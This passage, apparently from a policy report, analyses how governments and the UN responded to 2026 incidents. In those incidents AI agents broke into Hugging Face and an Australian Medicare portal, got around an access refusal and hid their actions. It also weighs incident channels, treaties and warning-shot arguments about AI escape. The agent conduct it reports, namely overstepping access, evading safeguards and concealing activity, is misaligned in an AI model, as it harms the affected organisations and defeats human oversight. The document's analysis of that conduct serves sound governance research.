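No American official said that containment had reassured them, as some should have if its effect were simply reassuring. Bessent came closest when he praised the banks, but he was not using that praise to play down the Hugging Face episode.

Containment may still have had an effect that nobody mentioned. If the agents had used their administrator access to delete the code and data that thousands of developers keep at Hugging Face, Trump would have found it harder to write about a hoax eight weeks later. Officials might also have kept their disbelief private. The limited harm probably made it easier to argue in public from disbelief, rivalry and liability. This is a guess about what would have happened if July had been worse, and the statements of 2026 are not enough to confirm it or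 rule it out.

The timing counts against a larger role for containment. Trump was looking at controls in July, when the public knew little more than that agents had broken in and OpenAI was investigating. He dismissed the danger in September, after METR had shown how many agents took part and how they hid their actions. If he had been weighing the evidence about safeguards, he should have become more concerned. Between July and September, the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and he had an election to think about. His July remark may also have meant less than it seemed to, since he gave no details.

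Earlier positions predict most of the responses better than the episode does. Hawley already had a bill on loss of control, Bessent had worried about the banks since spring, and Trump had opposed rules since he took office. This fits the theory that politicians compete to define what a crisis means. The theory explains Bannon's response less well, because his wish for a regulator goes against his general politics, although he may have distrusted technology companies long before July.

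### Domestic rules and international agreements

Almost everything that alarmed officials asked for was domestic. The kill switch, the independent audits that six House members proposed in July, Hawley's questions, Van Hollen's request for access and Sanders's ban would all apply to companies under American law, and none would bind China or any other country. To reach the fifth step in the alarmed minister's argument, a binding agreement between states, an alarmed official would also have to explain why national rules aren't enough. Trump and Vance kept saying that rules would let China win, which could be a reason for rules that bind both countries, but they used it to argue against having any rules.

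Altman wrote in September that companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". Among officials, Bessent came closest to this view. He did the most to turn the argument at home towards liability, and he rejected special treatment for AI companies there. But he also wanted an "incident line" with China and, according to JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026), common protocols for the gravest dangers, with uncontrolled agents first on his list. He described a channel and a dialogue, with no binding agreement.

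## How did other governments and international bodies read them?

Officials outside the United States also almost never argued that stopping the episodes was reassuring. Australian and French ministers cited the episodes as evidence that AI companies could not control their agents. Britain's foreign secretary relied more on the companies' own warnings than on the episodes. In their widely reported remarks, Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control but did not mention the break-ins. Several governments wanted some kind of international rules, but none appears to have proposed a draft treaty by early December.

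### Australia

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced the Medicare breach on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent had found a way around the portal after it refused the agent access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, wanted to "reassure the Australian public" that the impact was minor.

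Marles reassured people about the harm but called the incident a warning that AI needs guardrails. "The impact is relatively minor, but the incident is very serious," he told ABC radio, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). He could hardly have credited the safeguards, since nobody is known to have stopped the agent.

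Participants in the near-miss experiments mostly failed to make this distinction. Those experiments suggest that a government would dismiss the Medicare episode, in which no patient was harmed, but Australia's did not. One likely reason is that the portal belonged to the Australian government. Another is that by September Marles could compare the episode with the Hugging Face break-in and see a harmless intrusion as one of a series.

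Albanese complained most sharply about how OpenAI notified his government. He told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and had then done so by emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports OpenAI's explanation that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

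The government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released on 23 November at a senator's request:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
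- At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's staff found the email the following afternoon, during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real.
- Only nine days after the email had everyone who needed to know heard about it, including the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

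Some of the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Marles had described the agent's dealings with three other government websites as entirely normal, but according to the same timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts could be true if the agent merely asked for the data and accepted the refusal, but that is a charitable interpretation.

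The government then asked only for domestic measures. It set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review how agencies handle such incidents, whether anyone had committed a crime, and whether the law is suited to AI agents. Gallagher asked for the data on the ageing portal to be moved to a better-protected site. The Labor government also plans an AI safety law for 2027. The idea predates the breach, but the breach made it easier to argue for.

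An American company's agent had broken into an Australian government server, so the danger had crossed a border, as SARS and the fallout from Chernobyl did. But neither Albanese nor Marles asked for an international agreement in their reported remarks about the breach. Albanese complained directly to the company's chief executive, which may have seemed quicker.

### The United Kingdom

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of the July test in which it gave agents access to the internet. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that small rise may be due to people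 looking harder for such incidents after July.

The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made little of these findings when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He based his case on the fears of the people who make the technology, saying "we cannot ignore them" because "they are right". He also said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

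JD Vance had heard the same companies and suspected a Trojan horse. Neither his argument nor Miliband's depended on how anyone had caught or stopped the agents. Classified by its reasons, Miliband's speech therefore belongs with decisions argued on other grounds, although it reaches the same conclusion as the alarmed reading.

Miliband asked for rigorous testing, for governments to see what the companies are doing, and for stronger defences, since people would misuse AI even if governments tested every model. Few other officials acknowledged that prevention will sometimes fail. He also promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" and to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 cannot make law, so any agreement there would be a political commitment.

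### France and its neighbours

The most detailed alarmed response from any government came from Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister. In late August he told a gathering of French employers that AI should be accountable, and proposed that developers and governments evaluate models before release, monitor them afterwards, report incidents and share information between states. KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA* reports that he cited the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as an example of the danger, describing it as the creature escaping its creator.

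Two months later, Barrot set out the argument at length in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the magazine Le Grand Continent. He explains that France called the Security Council meeting because of the summer's accidents, which happened even though the companies had promised to secure their models better. He thinks the accidents prove that models can act outside the limits their designers set. He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident. This is the same gap in the record that would mislead Owen about how often people stop an escape.

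He writes that Claude models that should have had no internet access created false identities to spread malicious code. But the false accounts appeared in the British test, where the testers had deliberately switched the internet on, so he seems to have confused this test with Anthropic's own incidents. The British test is evidence about how agents behave once they have access, but not about whether isolation holds.

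Barrot also had reasons to be receptive. He describes Hugging Face as Franco-American, which makes France a victim of sorts. In his August speech, which was mainly about European sovereignty, he complained that a few Chinese or American monopolies might take the profits of AI. Strict rules for the most advanced models would fall mostly on those foreign companies. These reasons don't make his reading wrong, but he would probably have wanted such rules even without the episode.

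Finland and Norway, which have no known breach, went further on substance. In September President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Hindustan Times, it calls for international standards, mandatory testing before release, and laws to keep models that fail off the market. The two leaders held a video meeting on the subject on 30 October. El Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reports that Barrot, the French foreign minister, left the meeting calling for common rules and mechanisms to make sure everyone complies.

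Rules about release would miss most of the 2026 episodes, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, because those episodes began in training or in tests. Making tests compulsory could create more chances for agents to escape, unless the rules also specified how testers must isolate and monitor them. The declaration addresses the separate danger of a company selling a model that nobody can control.

### The Security Council session

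The Security Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 and held an informal dialogue on it on 2 September, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. The session on 23 September was the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France, which held the presidency that month, invited four outsiders to open the session: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

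Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying "The race is not a law of nature." He wanted independent evaluations, licences for the most advanced systems, and legal liability for developers.

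The two executives whose models had caused the trouble were more specific about international commitments than most of the states at the briefing. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then setting common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*. He also wanted an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents. Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do, report incidents and check safeguards.

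Delangue came closest to reading the episode as reassuring. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. He objected to science-fiction imagery and said that fear was a bad basis for decisions. He speaks with some authority because the agents attacked his company, Hugging Face. But *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. This weakens his account, since the defence depended on a capability that American developers would not have supplied in usable form. It is also uncertain whether the defenders stopped the agents or the agents had already finished.

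Delangue still asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, which is consistent with being reassured about the attack itself. He also argued that open models help correct an imbalance between a few companies and everyone else, a view one would expect from the head of a company that hosts them.

The sharpest disagreement among the states was between France and the United States. Barrot said that developers must not build capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, also thinks that understanding lags behind, but he infers that global rules should wait for it. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He wanted international bodies to help countries share good practice.

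The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. Kratsios added that the United States had already taken steps to make development safe and responsible. He was vouching for American policy in general, and the reports of his speech don't show that he cited anyone's handling of the July attack as evidence for it.

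The other members divided along familiar lines:

- Russia's deputy ambassador wanted people to keep control of AI, but through decisions made country by country. Any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.
- Denmark favoured global governance and regulation of the big technology companies.
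- Latvia proposed an informal group of experts to continue the Council's work.
- Greece thought the Council should consider the consequences for peace and leave technical rules to other bodies. It worried most about AI in nuclear command.

FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* notes that the European Union did not speak as an institution, although it already has a law covering general-purpose AI models. Its members spoke for themselves and asked for different things.

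The session produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. A binding Security Council resolution was never likely, though it could have imposed legal duties on every state faster than a treaty conference. Each permanent member has a veto, and the United States had said on two consecutive days that it opposed global rules. Russia would also have been an obstacle because it insisted on national decisions.

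António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, returned to the subject on 24 November and urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). A framework can be a treaty or a list of voluntary principles, so states that disagree about which they want can all welcome the proposal. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold states to the deadline.

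### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The two countries with the most advanced AI industries took the most concrete international step of the autumn. Like the hotline of 1963, it had been under discussion before the scare.

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, then sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024. Those talks went badly. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.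 Trump's team showed little interest in continuing the talks.

Anthropic's Mythos changed that. By May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, because the model's hacking ability had alarmed both governments. A senior American official told reporters that the two governments should set up a channel but hadn't decided what it would look like. The two sides therefore resumed talks because of a model's capability, before any agent had publicly escaped.

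The announcement came at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, on 25 September. During the visit Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The two governments then published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They match almost word for word, with two differences:

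| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump had decided that month that AI should be called super intelligence, and wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The wording could matter because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. An official who took the American name literally could decide that a clumsy AI agent breaking into a server was not a super intelligence incident.

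Neither text creates a legal duty, so a government that stayed silent about an incident would break no rule. The 1963 hotline at least rested on a signed memorandum. The AI channel had no start date when the leaders announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments also hadn't explained which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other.

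The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a speech by Scott Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He described the new dialogue as established, but said the two countries "are establishing" the channel. He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent's speech is not evidence that it did, because he could have been describing the September agreement.

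### What the channel would have carried

*US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US broadcaster VOA, includes two analysts' views on what might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, requiring serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

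Probably none of the six well-documented episodes of 2026 would have met Chan's threshold. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would have met Triolo's lower threshold if the portal had been Chinese. The lower threshold would be more useful because it would give both governments a record of near misses to learn from. It would also be harder to agree on, because each message would amount to admitting that a company in one country had broken into a computer in the other.

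Such admissions are the best argument for having a channel. A Chinese security agency would see an OpenAI agent probing a Chinese ministry as an American cyberattack, so a quick assurance from Washington that nobody had ordered it would matter a great deal. Washington could give that assurance only if it knew about the incident. Triolo says that both governments would need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and the United States had announced no such requirement by early December. During the twelve weeks before OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Washington could not have passed on anything about it through a presidential hotline.

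The arrangement also leaves out everyone else. Australia, whose government portal an OpenAI agent broke into, would still have to rely on an email to a public inbox.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits. He still thinks talks can help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

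### Victims, hosts and bystanders

| Government | Connection with the episodes | What officials cited | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Agent breached a government portal | The breach and the late notice | A domestic review; a law planned for 2027 |
| France | Partial home of Hugging Face | The OpenAI and Anthropic episodes | Common rules and ways to enforce them |
| United Kingdom | Tests the developers' models | The companies' own warnings | Testing, transparency, global principles |
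| Finland and Norway | No known breach; no leading developer | The need to control advanced models | International standards; a legal bar on failing models |
| United States | Home of the developers | Rivalry; the limits of understanding | Shared good practice; a channel with China |
| China | Home of rival developers | Human control; development alongside security | Better regulation and cooperation; a channel with the United States |

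Governments responded roughly as one would predict from their interests alone. Those that suffered a breach, or could claim to have been partly affected by one, cited the episodes most directly. The two that host the leading developers preferred talking to each other over accepting rules from anyone else. Countries whose companies would have the least to give up made the strictest demands.

France and the United States can both claim Hugging Face as partly theirs. Barrot treated the attack on it as a matter for the Security Council, while Trump did not mention it in his posts about an AI hoax. So having a victim at home did not determine how a government read the attack. The two governments may have differed because the United States hosts OpenAI, or because of their general attitudes to international institutions, but there are too few countries to separate these causes.

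China's reaction is the hardest to classify. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) summarise Fu Cong's speech as a call for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. Their summary does not mention the American companies' failures. China could have used those failures to embarrass the United States two days before the summit announcement, or to demand controls on American developers. Officials in Beijing may not have wanted to spoil the visit, and they may have considered that Chinese companies build agents too.

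### Did anybody ask for a binding agreement because of the episodes?

France came closest to calling for a binding agreement. Barrot gave the episodes as the reason for taking AI to the Security Council, asked states there to write common rules within the UN, and later called for mechanisms to ensure compliance. Rules with such mechanisms would normally mean a binding agreement, though in these statements he doesn't use the word treaty or say who would enforce the rules. His October essay calls the Council session the first stage of an international effort at regulation that will take time but is irreversible.

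Finland and Norway also asked for legally binding measures, but the published demands concern the release of dangerous models and aren't based on the July attack. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is the clearest candidate for a treaty, but it came from a company and addresses misuse by people, which none of the 2026 episodes involved. Australia had the strongest grievance but acted only under its own law.

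## If officials are reassured, is the case for a treaty weaker?

A government could accept that the safeguards worked and still need a treaty, depending on what the treaty is for. Published proposals vary widely, but most of their provisions serve one of four purposes:

- Governments tell each other about rogue AI episodes.
- They help each other to stop episodes that cross borders.
- They hold every developer to common rules, including the least careful one.
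- They limit a race that no state will leave alone.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) touches on all four. His draft would ban anyone from developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power, or "compute". It also includes emergency response plans, new communication channels and a commitment to avoid an arms race.

### Does stopping one episode remove the need?

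Suppose a developer shuts its agents down within an hour, but they have spent that hour inside a hospital's network in another country. The hospital still has to change its passwords and look for anything the agents left behind, so its government needs to hear about the episode even though the agents have been shut down. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Early Notification Convention, which also applies to nuclear accidents that engineers have already brought under control. Containment can make notification less likely, because a company that has quietly cleaned up has less reason to tell anyone.

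A treaty is one way to meet this need, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because Washington would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the White House Accord doesn't contain one. With such a rule, an informal channel might meet much of the need. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the planned US-China channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, but the channel would serve only those two countries.

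International help matters in episodes that a developer can't stop alone. Gruetzemacher sorts episodes by how much people must shut down to end them. Class 0 involves disrupting at most one data centre. Class 1 involves cutting off networks or computing infrastructure, with a coordinated international response if the AI system is hostile. Class 2 involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as power. The classes are meant for catastrophes, and the contained episodes of 2026 were Class 0 at most, so those episodes are no evidence about whether people could handle Class 1 or Class 2. To stop a system spread across several countries, a state would have to coordinate with the others or violate their sovereignty.

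Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that governments can design triggers that identify the incidents needing cross-border coordination. An agreement with such triggers would leave Class 0 incidents to the companies. An official who thinks companies handle those incidents well could sign the agreement without changing that view.

Common rules are aimed at developers other than the one that has just stopped an escape. Suppose ten developers each have ten escapes a year. Nine of them stop 99% of their escapes, and the tenth stops 60%. The nine careful developers together leave 0.9 escapes unstopped each year, and the tenth leaves four. Officials who study an episode at one of the careful companies will be right to conclude that its safeguards work, but that company accounts for only about 2% of the unstopped escapes.

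National law can deal with the tenth developer if it's in the same country, but may not reach it if it's abroad. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a private meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Most wanted countries to harmonise their practices, because a model developed in one country can run on infrastructure in a second and cause an incident in a third, and companies can exploit the differences between legal systems. Others replied that common standards are hard to achieve because countries differ in risk tolerance and capacity. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes compulsory audits, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. It accepts that this would work only if the United States and China both joined.

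A contained episode matters more to the case for a treaty that limits a race. States have little reason to limit a race to build AI if it will never be very dangerous, so a less worried official has a weaker reason to sign. But this holds only if he is less worried about the agents the race will produce, and people have only stopped ones that already exist. Success in one country also does little to change incentives in another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but cannot because their rivals would overtake them. They would face the same pressure after a well-handled episode.

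### The best case for doing without a treaty

A country with compulsory reporting, competent inspectors and the authority to shut systems down could deal with most episodes by itself. It could also make its infrastructure harder to attack. Gruetzemacher argues that such resilience measures are politically easier than slowing AI development and that governments can start on them immediately. Officials might do more good by protecting the power grid than by spending ten years negotiating a treaty.

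The United States didn't have such a system in 2026. Lee and Hedlin report that its main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, but it splits oversight among several bodies and has no central specialist agency. Companies did most of the work of stopping rogue AI episodes in 2026, so the successes don't show that any national system works, but they do suggest that a competent regulator could build on that work.

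A treaty is also slow and difficult to negotiate. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They didn't commit to binding rules, although campaigners said most of them supported work towards a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". *Treaty-Following AI* warns that even if states opened talks in good faith after an AI crisis, they would face hurdles such as agreeing how intrusively to monitor each other.

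A treaty imposes the same burdens whether or not the last episode was contained, but it offers less benefit if officials have good grounds for thinking the danger is smaller. This argument is sound, and it is much stronger against a limit on development, which would need inspections, than against a duty to send a message.

A treaty could also set binding rules for the wrong problem. Negotiators who had studied only the Hugging Face break-in might write rules about test environments, and the next episode might come from a product that millions of people use. Limits on compute have a similar weakness. Finke notes that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A cap also wouldn't have made OpenAI's staff investigate the message board sooner.

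*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines one possible solution, the framework convention, in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and later fill in the details through protocols. The IAEA's safeguards also began small. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but the safeguards are now extensive and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency.

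The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on emissions while scientists worked out what to do, but Finke points out that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. A framework without limits could therefore avoid the wrong rules but delay the right ones until it is too late. Finke would set limits at the start and decide later on the conditions for relaxing them, so a badly chosen limit would apply in the meantime.

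Governments can accept some of these provisions without the others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a strict proposal from If Anyone Builds It to stop anyone from building superintelligence, expects separate treaties to cover its different parts. An official reassured by a stopped episode has some reason to resist a cap on compute, but almost none to resist a duty to notify.

### Accidents that people blame on something else

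If reassurance doesn't remove the need for a treaty, alarm may not produce one either. The most detailed argument for this comes from people who badly want a treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues as follows:

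1. A superintelligent AI wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment.
2. So any AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.
3. People can then blame the disaster on something other than the race to build superintelligence.
4. So they may respond by building more AI.

The supplement describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that the AI was too stupid to notice, and that a more intelligent one would have refused.

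It cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew worldwide attention to these risks, and researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused it. Yet governments did little to restrict the experiments, and even the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 did not ban them.

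The other precedent, the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, suggests the opposite. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. The supplement accepts that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster as a reason to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand.

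The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. American officials blamed OpenAI's management and old security flaws, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face emphasised that his company had defended itself with AI. But the argument's August 2025 prediction that "it won't be news" when AIs tried harder to escape held up badly. Less than a year later, such an attempt was news almost everywhere and went to the UN Security Council.

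Step 1 is the most disputable. It assumes that AI systems will pass quickly from being too weak to frighten anyone to being too strong to stop. If there is a long period in between, people could see several alarming episodes that clearly involve agents pursuing their own goals and still be able to respond. The supplement's reason for doubting this is that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. That is a good reason to doubt that harm will grow in proportion to ability, but it doesn't show that clear warnings will be absent.

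A contained episode can neither reassure someone who accepts step 1 nor confirm their fear, because if people could contain the AI, it was not the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a treaty therefore doesn't depend on such episodes. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

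### Would any warning shot be enough?

People on internet forums about AI risk have argued over what event would change officials' minds. One suggestion is that engineers catch a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make it up, out of the company's computers. The model would have to defeat security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. This would show both skill and bad intentions, but a model capable of it might already be too capable to stop.

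For most of the candidate warning shots, a more dangerous AI would make the warning more convincing but leave people less time to act on it. Some contributors conclude that no warning shot will work, because people who lose faith in one safety measure will put their faith in another. The forecasting study in which AI sceptics would barely react to 100,000 deaths gives this view some support. Those sceptics would have been moved most by evaluators finding an AI that could replicate by itself and avoid shutdown, and even that would have raised their risk estimate only from 0.1% to 1%.

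Others have tried to list what a warning shot would need to succeed. It must happen early enough, shock people suddenly, and surprise those who had dismissed the danger. People must blame AI for it and react by wanting less AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready.

By these standards, the Hugging Face break-in did well on surprise and on blame, since nobody seriously doubted that AI agents had carried it out. It did poorly on shock because few people felt any harm. Its effect on the wish for less AI development was mixed. Cyber attacks are especially awkward as warnings because they give companies a reason to buy more AI for defence. If a hostile state used AI to cut off a city's electricity, people would probably blame the state rather than the AI.

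The most practical suggestion in these debates is to ask officials in advance which event would convince them that they had to act. An official who has named an event would find it harder to dismiss if it happened.

### Alarm at home and in competition

An official who is alarmed for the right reason may still want something other than a treaty. In the United States, most officials who were alarmed in 2026 asked for domestic rules. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence.

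Alarm can also speed up competition. A general who learns that 700 agents cooperated to break into a company's servers can see that the agents may be hard to control, and also that they might make a formidable weapon. If he thinks a rival's general has noticed this too, he may ask for more agents. Trump showed both reactions at a summit in Shenzhen in November, when he said that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence but opposed any global regulation of it.

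*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that the response to the bombing of Hiroshima was unified, whereas states have no consensus about the risks of AI. But the response to Hiroshima did not prevent an arms race. American and Soviet diplomats failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the IAEA was founded only in 1957.

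*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the leading states agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. That may be true, but two states can agree that a technology is dangerous and still each decide that it must have it first. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) thinks that any AI treaty will be vulnerable because a state could gain so much by cheating. He proposes that states publicly agree to impose penalties larger than what a state gains by cheating. This threat is credible only while the other states are strong enough to carry it out.

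### When containment needed cooperation

Containing a rogue AI may reassure officials, but it can still be an argument for an agreement if success depended on cooperation, as it did against SARS. The 2026 episodes give this argument modest support. Victims and AI companies helped each other, but no agreement between states required them to.

People cooperated voluntarily, so American companies that already do business with each other probably don't need a law requiring it. That's much less certain for rivals. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese company's servers, that company might have had to ask its government before sharing its records. An agreement made beforehand could settle whom to call and which records to send. This is an argument for agreements on notification and assistance, but not for a cap on compute.

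### Should a quiet record loosen a treaty?

Anyone who proposes limits on AI already has to decide how much a good safety record should count towards relaxing them, because most supporters don't want the limits to last forever. In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks what conditions a treaty should set for relaxing its limits. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the compute that developers may use to train an AI, and that the cap rises when a condition is met.

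One possible sign that the cap could be relaxed is an absence of AI-related incidents. Under the cap, people would probably still be using systems at least as powerful as today's, so incidents would show that it was too early to relax, and their absence would be what Finke calls "weak evidence" that relaxing was safer than people had thought. Finke objects to relying on this because somebody who wanted to keep the treaty could stage an incident and, more importantly, because a lack of incidents under restrictions doesn't show that unrestricted development would be safe.

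Quiet years under a cap could be weak evidence that unrestricted development is safe, because the cap may keep most years quiet either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official sees a 50% chance that unrestricted development would be dangerous. If it would be dangerous, he expects 90% of years under the cap to pass without a serious incident. If it would be safe, he expects 95%. One quiet year lowers his estimate of the danger to 49%, and ten in a row lower it to 37%. A single year with an incident would raise it from 50% to 67%.

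Finke grades each condition against four standards. Three of the seven conditions show the trade-offs:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

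The incident record's "medium" grade for accuracy seems too high, since Finke's own discussion gives the record little weight. Verification may also be harder than the grade suggests, because a company that knows an incident will prolong the cap has a reason to hide it.

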